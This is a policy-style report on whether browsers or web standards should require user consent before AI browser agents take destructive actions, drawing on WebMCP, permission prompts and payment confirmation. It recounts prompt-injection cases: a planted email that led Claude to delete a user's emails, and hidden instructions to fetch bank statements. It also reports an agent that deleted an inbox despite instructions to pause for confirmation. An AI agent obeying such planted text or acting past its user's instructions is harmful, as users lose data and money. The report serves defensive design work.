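# Should Web Browsers Enforce Consent for Destructive Actions by AI Agents?

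## Browsers, websites and the AI agents that act in them

A browser agent is an AI system that acts on websites for a user through the user's web browser. It reads pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms, and on sites where the user is signed in, it can buy, send, cancel and delete much as the user could. Browser makers and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops many of the web's technical standards, are working out what rules should apply to these agents. One idea under discussion is to require every browser to get the user's consent before an agent does something the user cannot easily undo, as browsers already do before a website can use the camera. The alternative is to leave that safeguard to individual websites, agent companies or browser makers.

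Anthropic encountered this problem in August 2025 while testing an extension that lets its Claude models operate the Chrome browser. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a test in which Claude read a planted email while working through a user's inbox. The email, which imitated a message from an employer, asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and said no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. After Anthropic added new defences, Claude recognised the same email as a probable phishing attempt and deleted nothing.

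That was a company's own experiment. Suppose it had happened to a user who had only asked the agent to tidy an inbox, and the messages could not be recovered. Who should have stopped it? The mail website provided a delete button and deleted the messages when the agent clicked it. The agent treated a stranger's email as an instruction. The browser passed the agent's clicks to the website, and no web standard required it to do anything else.

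Telling the agent to ask first may not be enough. In February 2026 an agent built with the software OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, despite instructions to pause for confirmation. The same workflow had run on a test inbox for weeks without trouble, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune*. A screenshot republished by Willison (2026) shows the agent running terminal commands rather than acting through a web browser, so a rule for browsers would not have applied. The case still shows that a model can fail to follow an instruction to ask. A check in other software can hold an action back whatever the model does.

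### How an agent operates a website

In *User Agents*, Yasskin and Capadisli (2026) use that term for web browsers and other intermediaries between people and the web, and hold that such software owes its user protection, honesty and loyalty. Their note comes from W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews the design of new web features, but W3C has not endorsed it. A browser agent is a second intermediary alongside the browser, and a different company may make it.

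*Threat Modeling Agentic AI Web Browsers* (Onofri, 2025) describes a W3C employee who wants to add Barcelona's public holidays to the staff calendar. Without an agent, the employee looks up the dates on the Catalan government's website, logs in to W3C's system and enters them. An agent given the same request opens a browser window, lists the holidays and asks to use the employee's credentials for the calendar.

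An agent can often act on a website without asking for access, because the user has already logged in. After a login, the website usually gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request so that the site can recognise the user. An agent working in this signed-in session needs no password, and its request to delete a message reaches the mail service with the same cookie as the user's own request would. This access makes the agent useful, but it also means that the agent's mistakes count as the user's actions.

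One of the two ways an agent can act on a page is actuation, in which it operates the page by simulated clicks and typing. According to InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome*, the agent retrieves the page's structure, works out what each button is for, analyses screenshots, and calculates the coordinates at which to click. It then looks at the result and plans again. This method works on almost any site, but it is slow and fragile. An advertisement that loads late can move a button and break the whole sequence.

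In a tool call, the agent runs a named function that the page offers to agents. Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* demonstrates the difference with a booking form. An agent that reads the form must interpret more than 40 page elements. If it can use tools instead, it chooses `bookSlot` from three tools and supplies a date, time, name and email address, and the page's own code makes the booking.

This distinction matters for consent because it affects what the browser can show the user before an action. For a tool call, the browser has a function name and a set of values, whereas for a simulated click it may have little more than a screen position and whatever label the page has put there.

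Agents of both kinds are spreading fast, although few of them seem to be buying anything yet. *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026) cites the network company Cloudflare, which saw daily requests from AI agents grow by more than 1,700% in the year to September 2026. It also cites the security firm HUMAN, which found that only 2.3% of agent visits in June 2026 landed on checkout and payment pages, against 79% on product and search pages. *W3C will Regeln für KI-Agenten im Web* (Cornelißen, 2026) treats this as a reason to settle the rules now, before a large share of orders goes through agents. The argument is reasonable for purchases, but we can learn little from the figures about how often agents delete emails or documents, because almost all of the traffic that HUMAN counted went to shops, media and travel sites.

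### WebMCP in outline

WebMCP is a draft browser interface intended to give web pages an agreed way to offer tools that agents can call. Staff of Microsoft and Google proposed it in August 2025. It is named after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an existing method for connecting AI systems to outside services. According to Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation, a site can register a tool in JavaScript or by adding attributes to an ordinary HTML form. The page supplies a name such as `checkout`, a plain-language description, and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts. It can also attach hints, such as one indicating that the tool only reads data. The agent can see all of this information but not the tool's code.

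The unofficial guide *WebMCP* breaks a call into five steps:

1. The page registers the tool with the browser.
2. The agent asks the browser for the current list of tools.
3. The agent requests a call, with values that fit the schema.
4. The browser mediates the call and runs the page's function, using the user's session.
5. The function returns a result to the agent.

At the fourth step, the browser handles the request before the page's code runs, so it could in principle stop there and ask the user.

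WebMCP is still an experiment. *Intent to Experiment*, from Chrome's feature tracker Chromestatus, schedules a public trial for Chrome versions 149 to 156 and estimates a full release in version 157. Microsoft's *WebMCP* page lists a separate trial in its Edge browser that expires on 17 November 2026. OpenAI supports the interface in the browser inside its ChatGPT desktop app, where, Search Engine Journal reports, tools work within the current page and signed-in session. The interface is also still changing. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) notes that the group behind the draft removed one of its original methods in March 2026 and later moved the whole interface to a different part of the browser's programming environment.

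### Prompt injection and the same-origin policy

The planted email in Anthropic's test was a prompt injection, which is text in a page or message that an agent mistakes for instructions. Language models are vulnerable to this because the user's request and the contents of a web page both reach them as text, and Onofri points out that they cannot always tell legitimate input from malicious input. An attacker can plant the text in a comment, a product review or an email without access to the user's computer, and can make it invisible to human readers.

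Browsers have long used the same-origin policy to defend against hostile websites. An origin is the combination of a protocol, a host name and a port, so `https://mail.example` and `https://bank.example` are different origins. Code from one origin generally cannot read another origin's data, which stops a malicious page in one tab from reading a bank statement open in the next. WebMCP uses the same boundary by default. A page and any frames from its own origin can register tools, but an embedded frame from another origin can do so only if the page allows it.

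An agent can carry information across that line. In its current advice to users, Anthropic calls prompt injection the biggest risk for AI tools that use a browser, and gives the example of a harmless-looking to-do list with hidden instructions for Claude to fetch the user's bank statements. The to-do page's own code could never read those statements, but an agent with access to the bank's site can, and every request it makes there is one the user could have made. Le Hegaret compares the danger to cross-site scripting, an older attack in which someone smuggles code into a trusted page, with the difference that ordinary text is now enough.

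Even if browsers could make agents perfectly respect the policy that keeps sites apart, it would not have saved the messages in the inbox case. The malicious email and the delete button belonged to the same mail website, so the agent never crossed from one origin to another.

### Four places for a safeguard

The website is the most obvious place for a safeguard. The mail service could ask before it deletes several hundred messages, or keep them recoverable for a month. The original WebMCP proposal, *WebMCP API Proposal* (Walderman, Nolan and colleagues, 2025), shows how the code of a shop's purchase tool could open a dialog and abandon the order unless the user clicks OK. The advantage of this site-drawn confirmation is that the shop knows exactly what its own function does. But the dialog exists only where a developer has written it, and Chrome's documentation describes it as optional.

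A website might also try to keep agents out altogether. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over people using its agentic browser, Comet, to shop, and won an injunction. As Nabors recounts, Amazon lost the injunction on appeal in August 2026, and the case continues.

The agent could also enforce consent. Its developer can train the model to recognise attacks, add filters that look for suspicious instructions, and program the agent to check with the user. At launch, Claude for Chrome asked users to confirm before it published, purchased or shared personal data. Safeguards that rely on the model's judgement reduce the chance of a bad outcome but don't rule it out. In Anthropic's August 2025 tests of 123 cases, new defences cut the success rate of attacks from 23.6% to 11.2%. Those figures describe old models. They also come from an "autonomous" mode in which Claude asked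 less often, so they don't measure how much the confirmations help.

Brosset (2026), who works on Microsoft's Edge, observes that the browser sits between the page and the agent in WebMCP and can therefore enforce its own security policies. It could require browser-mediated consent by holding a tool call, showing the user what the agent is about to do, and running the page's function only if the user approves. Where one company makes both the browser and the agent, as OpenAI does with the browser in its ChatGPT app, it is harder to distinguish an agent's safeguard from a browser's, though it still matters whether the check depends on the model.

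Finally, a web standard could require the check in every browser that conforms to it, which is what "platform level" means here. Much of the disagreement is over the step from one browser asking to a standard requiring every browser to ask. If Chrome asks before an agent deletes mail, that is Google's decision about its own product. Google can reword or drop the prompt in the next update, and people who use other browsers don't benefit from it. Website developers could rely on a standard's requirement in every conforming browser. The standard would also have to specify which actions it covers, what the user must see and what happens after a refusal, precisely enough for engineers at competing companies to build the same thing. It is consistent to want every browser maker to ask and still think that no standard should specify how.

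So far, the WebMCP developers have relied mainly on agents for safeguards. In its plan for the trial, the Chrome team says that agents should guard against prompt injection and should pass sensitive information between origins only with the user's consent. A proposal to give the browser a larger role, by letting tools trigger a consent request, is still open.

### How a web standard is made

W3C cannot compel anyone to adopt its standards. Browser makers implement them because they benefit when websites work in every browser, and its process exists to get them to agree. New ideas often start in a Community Group, which anyone may join and whose drafts have no official standing. If an idea gathers support, it can move to a Working Group, which has a charter reviewed by W3C's members and can produce formal standards. Along the way, the TAG examines how the feature fits the rest of the web,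 other groups review its privacy and security, and browser makers state whether they favour it. A browser maker may meanwhile run an origin trial, in which websites sign up to use an unfinished feature with real visitors for a limited time.

The Web Machine Learning Community Group took on WebMCP in September 2025. At its meeting on 18 September, the group discussed both unattended automation and cases where a user and an agent share the same page. The minutes, W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2025), record the decision to focus WebMCP on "human in the loop use cases initially". This matched the group's new charter, under which "the user maintains visibility and remains in control". Alex Nahas, a participant, suggested returning to unattended automation once the group had worked out the security side.

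Much of the later argument about consent depends on that decision, because a browser can only ask for consent if someone is there to answer. But the group did not specify which actions require consent, or whether the site, the agent or the browser should ask for it. The decision also does not prevent unattended use. According to Chrome's documentation, updated in October 2026, tools may run in a browser with no visible window, although WebMCP is designed primarily for a person at a local browser.

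On 25 June 2026 the group resolved to ask the TAG and W3C's privacy and security groups for formal reviews, and it was already preparing to move to a Working Group, according to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026). None of the three had formally responded by 20 August. W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) records that at that day's meeting Dominic Farolino called security one of the biggest sticking points and said that people new to WebMCP confused it with other features and with questions about the same-origin policy. A threat model, a systematic list of what could go wrong, was still in draft. The makers of Firefox and Safari had not settled their positions by early November.

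None of this stops a browser maker from releasing the feature. Chrome's plan included a promise to request a TAG review before shipping, but not to wait for approval. At W3C's annual meeting in Dublin in late October, participants discussed agents more generally. Le Hegaret had prepared his paper for that meeting, and Cornelißen reports that its proposals include a working group for agents and approvals before sensitive actions. *Reflections from TPAC 2026*, by W3C Advisory Board member de Vries (2026), reports broad consensus on forming an Agentic Web Working Group.

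## How browsers came to ask permission for cameras, location and notifications

The case for browser-mediated consent relies on the permission prompts that browsers already show for cameras, location and notifications. Browser makers took more than a decade to build that system and spent much of that time looking for ways to ask users less often.

### Prompts, frames and clicks

Location and camera access arrived as separate features with separate prompts. A page requests the camera by calling the JavaScript function `getUserMedia`, which Mozilla enabled starting with Firefox 20. According to Mozilla's early design notes, *Media/getUserMedia/Desktop gUM UI*, the group writing the specification decided that the browser must control the whole permission interface. Firefox had to state clearly that a website was requesting the camera and ask whether to allow it. It also had to make sure the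 user knew the camera was running, even when another window covered the browser, though the notes left open exactly how.

A page still could not check directly whether it had permission. It could only try the feature, which often triggered a prompt. The Permissions API, which Chrome has supported since version 43 and Firefox and Safari adopted later, lets a page check first. In an example from W3C's *Permissions* (2025), a news site shows local news if the user has already granted it access to their location, national news if the user has refused, and a button offering local news if the user has not decided. The API only reports the current state, so the site must still call the location feature to trigger a prompt.

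The same draft gives other standards a common framework for permissions. It defines a "powerful feature" as one that needs the user's express permission, and any specification that adds one must register its name. Cáceres (2026), one of the draft's editors, wrote in July that the draft "owns" the concept of permissions in browsers "very much on purpose", because the group behind it wants anyone dealing with permissions to go through that group. If browser makers treated an agent's destructive actions as a permission, they would be joining a system with existing rules and gatekeepers.

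Many pages contain frames from other companies, such as a map or an advertisement. Permissions Policy, a companion standard once named Feature Policy, lets a site decide which features those frames can use. Under W3C's *Permissions Policy* (2026), the camera, microphone and location are blocked by default in frames from another origin, and the site has to lift the block with an `allow` attribute. Mozilla's *[meta] Feature Policy allow attribute MVP* planned the same defaults for Firefox, to make embedded third parties "less capable by default". A site can use the policy only to withhold a feature, not to grant one.

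This control applies to frames, not scripts. An advertising script that runs directly in a page shares the page's permissions, so a user who lets a shop see their location may also be letting an advertiser see it. Karlin (2026) proposed in *Intent to Prototype* that Chrome intervene, arguing that users intend their consent for the site and "not necessarily" for every third-party script on it.

Browsers also restrict when a page can use some features, based on user activation, the browser's record that the user has just interacted with the page. WHATWG's *User interaction*, a chapter of the HTML standard, presents user activation as a defence against annoyances such as pop-up windows and vibrating phones. Pressing a mouse button, lifting a finger from a touchscreen and pressing most keys all count as interaction, according to MDN's *Transient activation*, a reference page for developers. Moving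 the mouse or scrolling does not.

The standard distinguishes between "transient activation", which soon expires, and "sticky activation", which means only that the user has interacted with the page at some point. Some features also use up transient activation. *The User Activation API*, from WebKit, the project behind Safari's engine, gives the example of a button whose code opens the system's sharing menu and then tries to open a new window. The sharing menu uses up the activation from the click, so the new window fails to open. Each browser decides how long unused transient activation lasts, typically a few seconds. Browsers once differed much more widely in how they handled activation, as Ahmed and Medley explained in *Making user activation consistent across APIs* when Chrome changed its approach.

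User activation is weak evidence of what someone wants. It shows that the user did something on the page a moment ago, but the page's code determines what happens next. It is also no longer safe to assume that a person did the clicking when an agent can operate the page.

Websites had come to rely heavily on asking to send notifications without waiting for a click. In Mozilla's *Require user gestures for push notifications*, a discussion among Firefox developers, one participant calculated that requiring a user gesture would have a "breakage rate of 99%". The participant thought the data looked worse for users than for web developers. In WebKit, a request to send notifications now uses up an activation. Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome and Edge are built, added a feature that predicts which prompts a user is very unlikely to accept and shows those more quietly.

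### One camera request from start to finish

Suppose that a user visits a video-call site, `https://meet.example`, for the first time. The request goes through these steps:

1. The page's script calls `getUserMedia` and asks for video. It may do this when the user clicks "Join", or as soon as the page loads if the developer wrote it that way.
2. The browser prepares a request for the permission named "camera".
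3. The browser refuses at once if the page did not arrive over a secure connection, or if Permissions Policy has switched the camera off for that page or frame.
4. The browser looks in its permission store for an entry that matches both the camera and the site's origin. "Granted" lets the request through, usually without a prompt, and "denied" refuses it. With no entry, the state is normally "prompt".
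5. In the "prompt" state, the browser asks the user.
6. The browser stores the answer as "granted" or "denied" and gives the script either a video stream or an error.

If the computer has several cameras, the fifth step can be a choice between them. W3C's *mediacapture extensions* describes a version in which the user gives permission by picking a camera.

The permissions draft fixes the order of these checks, the three states and what each state means for the page, but leaves the prompt to browser makers. A note beside the fifth step calls it "intentionally vague about the details of the permission UI", and W3C wants browsers to be able to try many designs. One browser can put the question beside the address bar and another in the middle of the window. Browsers can also word it differently and treat a prompt left unanswered for a while as refused.

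A "granted" state might last until the user closes the page, for a set period, or indefinitely. The specification for a feature should suggest a duration, but the browser and the user determine the actual one. When the permission expires, the state goes back to "prompt".

So browser makers could agree on a consent rule for agents without agreeing on a dialog. But if that rule were as loose as the draft's, a browser that approved most agent actions by its own policy could arguably still conform. The draft's definition of "granted" includes decisions the browser makes on the user's behalf, and the draft allows browsers to infer what a user wants from the behaviour of other users. To guarantee that a person sees each deletion, a standard would need a stricter rule than the one for cameras.

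A draft browser standard at ETSI, a European standards body, may strengthen the existing practice. The standard would support the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. A revision by Thompson-Yvetot requires browsers to get express permission before a page uses a powerful feature and to protect the prompt from manipulation by the page. The draft covers what web pages may use, so it would not by itself apply to an agent that presses a delete button.

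### The case against more prompts

Chromium's *You Probably Don't Need a Permission Prompt* advises designers of new web features to look for something better than a prompt. Developers often trigger prompts as soon as someone arrives at a site, before the person has any reason to say yes. Prompts can also be hard to understand. When a site asks to use the fonts on a computer, the user sees a question about font files, but the risk is that the site could later recognise them by their particular collection of fonts. A prompt interrupts people while they are thinking about what they want to do on the site, and it has little room to explain a technical risk.

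Chromium calls it a "design smell" when a feature's designers cannot make its purpose and risks understandable, and suggests that a permission may then be the wrong protection. It prefers designs in which the user starts the process. In a file picker, for example, choosing a photo to upload also shows consent, so the browser does not need to ask separately. A browser could handle fonts the same way by showing its own list and telling the site only which font the user chose. Where a feature still needs permission, the user could grant more limited access, such as to an approximate location or for one visit.

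Under the guidance, prompts are still suitable when people can judge whether the feature is useful to them, can foresee how a site might abuse it, and get a clear signal while it is in use. "Delete 340 messages from your inbox?" meets the first two conditions fairly well, since most people understand what they could lose. It fails the third because the deletion may be over before the user can notice it. The complaint about timing also applies to agents, because an agent would ask its questions whenever a long task required them, and the user might be doing something else by then.

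People from Apple, Google, Mozilla, Opera and several universities discussed many of the same problems at a workshop in 2022. W3C's report on the workshop describes "significant interest" in permissions that users start themselves. Participants were unsure whether people understood what they agreed to when they shared sensitive information with a site. They also heard that people who see too many warnings they don't care about get used to clicking through them. One suggestion was to offer an undo option instead of asking permission when the only risk was annoyance. That would suit an agent that archives a newsletter, provided the mail service can restore it. But it doesn't cover the actions that matter most here, such as deleting a year's correspondence, because they risk more than annoyance.

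Another group at the workshop considered tying permissions to tasks instead of sites. Their example was one origin hosting both a video-call app and a text editor. The browser could let the site use the camera during a call and cut it off when the user switched to the editor. But the browser could not stop the call app from passing data to the editor, because both belonged to the same origin. The group also warned that time limits could add friction and make matters worse, and asked whether there were better ways to define where a task starts and ends. Agents may make the start easier to identify, since the user normally begins by stating the task.

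Participants wanted a forum where browser makers could agree on how to design prompts, but the report treats binding design rules as outside the scope of specifications. A standard that dictated the exact wording of a deletion warning would break with that custom.

### From prompts to buttons

Chrome's developers built user-started permission requests into HTML with the `<permission>` element, a button that a site could place in its page while the browser controlled the text and icon. The first version, described in Chrome for Developers' *An origin trial for a new HTML &lt;permission&gt; element*, covered only the camera and microphone. Clicking the button opened the browser's own prompt, so the user had to act twice but chose when to be asked. Chrome for Developers' *Rethink web permissions* (2025) argues that the click also gives the browser a direct signal of what the user wants. The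 browser can then help someone who blocked the camera earlier and has changed their mind.

The browser limits how such a button can look because a site could try to disguise it. *Introducing the &lt;usermedia&gt; HTML element* (Viana and Le, 2026) lists the limits on one of the button's successors, including a minimum text size, a minimum contrast between text and background, and a ban on transparency. It also cites trial results from Cisco, where users who had at first refused access later granted it about 10% of the time with the old prompts and more than 65% of the time with the new element. A higher grant rate is a sensible goal when people are trying to join a call, but it would be the wrong goal for a deletion prompt, which is useful only if people sometimes refuse.

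After feedback on the design, the Chrome team replaced the single element for every permission with separate elements for different features, a change recorded in W3C TAG's *Media Capture Capability Elements (part of PEPC)*. The first was `<geolocation>`, which arrived in version 144 (Chrome for Developers, *Chrome 144*, 2026). `<usermedia>`, which covers the camera and microphone together, was due to follow in version 149.

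Jan-Ivar Bruaroey, an editor of the camera standard, objected to that launch in the discussion of Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026), asking whether a site could use the new element to get permission before it turned the camera on. The web's established practice is to ask at the point of use, and Bruaroey called departing from it "a regression of the web model". Google paused the launch in May to address feedback, then released the element in Chrome 151, which Chrome for Developers (2026) announced in July. Chrome Platform Status lists separate `<camera>` and `<microphone>` elements for version 153. In September, Igalia (2026), a software consultancy that tracks browser support, recorded support for `<camera>` in only one of the three main browser engines.

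Bruaroey's point about timing also applies to agents, because a user who approves deletions at the start of a task does not yet know which messages the agent will select. The button is harder to adapt because it relies on a person looking at the page and deciding to click.

### Guarding a camera and guarding a deletion

Some of this system would work for agents with little change. The browser can draw a confirmation that neither the page nor the agent can alter, and treat no answer as a refusal. WebMCP already treats embedded frames much as Permissions Policy does. A standard can require the confirmation and let browser makers decide how it looks.

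The comparison gets weaker when we look at what the browser is guarding. A page can reach a camera only through the browser, so the browser can keep the video from the site. W3C's *Media Capture and Streams* even lets a browser mute a camera that is already running. A request for the camera also means the same thing on every website.

When an agent deletes an email, the deletion happens on the mail service's server. The browser can block the agent's click, but it can't identify which clicks delete things. A button marked "Delete" might move a message to a bin for 30 days, while one marked "Clean up" might destroy it for good. Only the service's code determines what each button does. With a WebMCP tool, the action at least has a name, but the site chooses it. Participants in the 2022 workshop noticed that the browser similarly can't determine what happens to personal data once it reaches a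 server.

A camera permission protects the user from a website they may not trust, whereas in Anthropic's inbox test the danger came from the agent. Browsers normally key permissions to the site's origin and don't record who is operating the browser. The permissions draft allows a feature to define a different kind of key, so a standard could in principle record which agent was acting and on which site. Browsers would then need a reliable way to distinguish agents from one another and from the user.

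A stored permission would have made the result of that test worse. If the user had once let the agent delete a newsletter, and the browser had recorded deletion as "granted" for the mail site, it would have let the agent delete messages there when the planted email arrived, without asking the user. A user who lets a site use the camera today will probably want to allow it tomorrow, but agreeing to delete one message is very little evidence that the user would agree to delete the next.

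Browsers can ask for permission every time, as they do for screen sharing. W3C's *Screen Capture* requires the browser to let the user choose what to share on each occasion. Text proposed in a 2018 discussion of the permissions standard allowed only the states "prompt" and "denied" for screen sharing, so that a browser could never store "granted". Bruaroey (2018) called this restriction a design requirement, due to security risks. A rule for deletions could include the same restriction, but the prompt would be harder to write. The browser can list the open windows itself for screen sharing, but it would depend on the site or the agent to identify the messages about to be deleted.

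A mistaken deletion is also harder to correct. Someone who regrets turning on a camera can turn it off, and the site gets no more video. Withdrawing permission after a deletion only prevents the next one, and the user can get the messages back only if the mail service kept a copy.

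## How browsers confirm payments and sign-ins

Payments are the closest precedent for a rule on destructive actions, because a payment is a single act with consequences and the user often can't reverse it alone. Browser makers, banks and card companies have spent about ten years working out how a browser can show that a person agreed to a payment. Their work has produced the Payment Request API, which lets a shop use a payment window drawn by the browser, and a draft called Secure Payment Confirmation (SPC), which adds a signature that the customer's bank can check.

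### The Payment Request API

To use W3C's *Payment Request API*, a shop's page creates a `PaymentRequest` object with the payment methods it accepts and the details of the sale, including a total with a currency and a value. When the page calls `show()`, the browser opens its payment window, where the user approves the payment. The browser then gives the shop a response that it can use to collect the money. Each payment method defines the structure of its own response, so different wallets can return quite different data. The shop then calls `complete()` to report whether the payment succeeded.

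Under the version that W3C adopted as a standard in 2022, `show()` works only if the user has just clicked or pressed a key. A later draft lets browsers skip that check. McGruer (2024), who works on payments in Chrome, explained that the draft allows this because some shops send customers to a payment company's page after they click "Pay", and the company wants to start the payment without asking for another click.

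Cáceres objected in March 2026 that a browser could now ignore user activation entirely and still conform, and that designers of another feature were citing the change as a precedent. He wanted to restore the rule and revive capability delegation, a stalled proposal that would let one page pass a click's authority to another. Byers (2026), also at Google, doubted that the proposal covered full redirects. W3C TAG's *Capability Delegation stalled* (2026) records that the TAG saw potential for abuse and wanted the work to continue. The looser text is still a draft, as McGruer (2026) pointed out, but it shows how a mandatory check can become optional once it interferes with ordinary checkouts. A consent rule for agents would face the same pressure.

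The API originally included a payment method called basic-card, in which the browser filled in the user's card number and expiry date and sent them to the shop. W3C's *Payment Request API* (2019) still used it as the example of a response. Chrome removed basic-card in 2022. It saved typing, but the shop received much the same details as it would from an ordinary form, so the bank had nothing new to check.

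Digital wallets have had more success with the API. According to the minutes in W3C's *Web Payments WG Meeting* (2025), Apple now adds new Apple Pay features only through Payment Request, and no longer to its older code library. Cathy Li of Meta reported that logging in to Google Pay in Facebook's built-in browser could take up to a minute without the API, but that customers finished the whole checkout within 20 seconds with it.

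Many merchants still kept their own checkout pages. According to W3C's *Web Payments WG* (2025), Apple's Nick Shearer thought the API had disappointed partly because merchants already had forms that worked. Stripe, a payment processor, found that many merchants wanted full control over how their checkout looked. McGruer told the group that some merchants were refusing to write any JavaScript for payments and would only add a link to their page.

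Uneven browser support made the extra work of using the Payment Request API harder to justify. Rakuten, a Japanese retailer and payment company, wanted its merchants to use the API, but they would have had to build a second version for Safari. *Aligning the PaymentRequest API implementation to the current spec*, by the Mozilla developer edenchuang, describes Firefox's version as outdated. A browser rule that covered only purchases through this API would therefore miss a large share of online shopping.

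### What a passkey signature proves

Web Authentication, or WebAuthn, is the standard behind passkeys. When a user registers with a site, the user's device creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key and gives the site the public one. At each later sign-in, the site sends a new random number called a challenge. The user unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the challenge together with the site's address. The site checks the signature with the public key. A signature made on a fake site won't work on the real one because it covers the wrong address, and nobody can replay an old signature because each challenge is new.

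An agent can click "Sign in", but it can't touch the sensor to confirm a passkey. John Bradley of Yubico, which makes security keys, told the Web Payments Working Group in November 2025 that passkeys require the user to be present. That requirement applies only to the sign-in, so a site can't use the passkey to tell who clicked "Delete" an hour later.

An ordinary passkey signature also does not record what the user agreed to. A bank could put the payment amount in the challenge, but W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) calls this a misuse of the field. Each bank would probably use its own format, and no browser would show the amount to the customer.

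The group behind WebAuthn has considered a more general feature, called transaction confirmation, in which the user would see the details of an action before signing. Tim Cappalli reported at the November 2025 meeting that the group had closed the issue because too few people came to discuss it, and had since reopened it. The W3C minutes record no expectation that browsers would display unstructured text. Without that, the method would be hard to reuse for deletions, because sites usually describe what they are about to delete in free text.

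### A purchase with Secure Payment Confirmation

Suppose a user buys running shoes from `https://shop.example` for €85, plus €4 for delivery. The user's bank has already registered a passkey for the card, and both the shop and the browser support SPC. The purchase goes through these steps:

1. The user enters the card details and clicks "Pay €89".
2. The shop contacts the bank, which asks for proof that the customer agrees. The bank sends a random challenge and the identifiers of the passkeys that it accepts for this card.
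3. The shop's page creates a `PaymentRequest` containing the challenge, the identifiers, the name of the card, the shop's name and address, and a total of €89. It then calls `show()`.
4. The browser displays the shop, the card and the total in a window that the page's code cannot bypass. The user can continue, choose another way to authenticate, or cancel.
5. The user continues and unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint.
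6. The device signs a record of the challenge, payee, card and total. The browser returns the signed record to the shop.
7. The shop forwards it to the bank. The bank checks the signature and compares the total and payee with the payment that the shop asked it to approve. If they match, the bank can authorise the payment.

The last step protects the customer from a dishonest shop. Suppose the shop asked the bank for €890 but gave the browser a total of €89. The customer would approve €89, and the bank would see that the signed total didn't match the €890 request. W3C gives a similar example with $100 and $1, and notes that banks today have to trust that the merchant showed the right amount. The browser assembles the record itself, so the shop's code can't change the total after the customer has seen it.

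Like the permissions draft, the SPC draft lets browser makers design their own window, but it is stricter about the window's contents because the bank will rely on them. A rule for deletions could work the same way if someone could define what the browser must show.

SPC adds a second signature from a browser-bound key, which stays on one device. Many passkeys now synchronise across a user's phones and computers, and some financial regulators may not accept a synchronised key as proof that the customer had a particular device.

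Trials reported in the W3C minutes show that people will complete a confirmation drawn by the browser, but neither Stripe nor Visa reported testing whether customers notice a wrong amount, which is the more relevant question for this report. In Stripe's 2022 pilot with Wise, a money-transfer company, conversion was 7% higher than with one-time codes, and checkout was four times faster than in the older process. The gain in conversion shrank to 1% at larger scale, and fraud was only slightly lower than in similar transactions. Visa tested the newer design with six people, who liked its speed and trusted the window.

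SPC is still a draft standard. W3C requires two independent browser implementations that work together before it can advance. In November 2025, Google's Rick Byers told the group that the company had offered to contribute the feature to WebKit and had received no response. Sameer Tare of Mastercard thought SPC next needed support across browsers.

### The European rule on amount and payee

In the EU, technical rules under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) require "strong customer authentication" for most electronic payments. The customer must prove their identity with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know, something they have, and something they are. For online payments, the rules also require dynamic linking, which means that the customer must see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be valid only for that amount and payee. Some payments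 are exempt, including many of €30 or less.

SPC fits this rule well because its signature covers both facts. But European law places the duty on the bank or other payment provider and lets it choose the method, so a bank can use its own app instead of the browser. The provider can also refuse the payment, whereas a browser rule for agents would rely on software that often can't tell what a request will do.

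Newer European requirements may push payments away from the browser's method. The technical specification for paying with the EU's digital identity wallets requires the bank to learn which kinds of authentication the customer used. Passkey providers generally don't supply that evidence, and Google and Apple have said they won't (W3C, 2025). McGruer agreed that passkeys were unlikely to comply on their current course. Jean-Luc di Manno of the testing company Fime concluded that people in the EU would always have to use a wallet.

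### The same purchase with an agent

Suppose the user tells a browser agent to buy size 42 running shoes from the same shop for less than €100. The agent compares several pairs, puts one in the basket, fills in the address and card details, and clicks "Pay €89". It can do the first three steps without the user.

The agent has to stop at the fourth step, when the browser's window asks the user to decide. The fifth step needs the user's fingerprint or PIN. After the user has approved the payment, the agent can carry on, for example by saving the receipt. Nick Telford-Reed, who co-chairs the Web Payments Working Group, said this was legally necessary in regulated markets. In W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* (2025), he said that agentic payments couldn't rely on a card stored with the shop, because the user has to sign the amount, currency and merchant.

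How much this stop helps depends on what has gone wrong. If a planted product review has led the agent to choose a pair for €389, the user will see the price and can cancel. The bank would notice nothing, because the amounts from the shop and the browser would match. If the agent has picked the right shoes but in size 24, even a careful user may miss it, because the browser shows only the total, not the items. Vaughn (2026) calls this the "last meter" problem, where an agent can search, compare and pay correctly and still get the wrong product.

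Vasilii Trofimchuk of the payments company Block proposed in 2025 that SPC should show and sign the individual items in a purchase. Telford-Reed was sceptical. He reminded the group that Visa had once written a specification for line items, and he called passing them along "a catastrophe". Even in payments, there seems to be little agreement on standard fields beyond the total.

The agent might also never reach the browser's window. If the user has saved a card with the shop and the bank doesn't ask for authentication, the shop can charge the card as soon as the agent clicks. Shearer estimated at the November 2025 meeting that 98% of transactions in the United States involve no extra check, while Cip Blujdea of Stripe said that about 1.5% go through 3-D Secure, the card industry's system for letting a bank authenticate an online customer. The agent in our example stops because the bank requires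 authentication. Neither Payment Request nor SPC makes the browser intervene when the bank doesn't require it.

The W3C draft defines an automated mode so that developers can test their checkouts. In this mode, the browser acts as if the user had read and accepted the payment, without showing anything. Browsers are supposed to verify first that they are running in an automation context. But an agent may control a browser through much the same tools, so a rule for agents could not safely assume that no real purchase is at stake just because the browser is automated.

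### Signed mandates

A shopping agent is less useful if the user must be present to confirm every payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is meant to preserve evidence of the user's consent when they are absent. According to AP2's documentation, payment systems are designed for a person using a trusted interface, such as a merchant's website. When an agent pays instead, the merchant has no proof that the user authorised that particular purchase.

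AP2 uses digitally signed records called mandates. An intent mandate records what the user asked for, such as shoes in size 42 for under €100. A cart mandate lists the exact items and price the shop offers. A payment mandate carries information about the payment to the card network and the bank. Google's presentation (Larmanjat and Vighetti, in *AI in payments innovation*) pairs the cart mandate with purchases made when the user is present and the intent mandate with those made when the user is absent.

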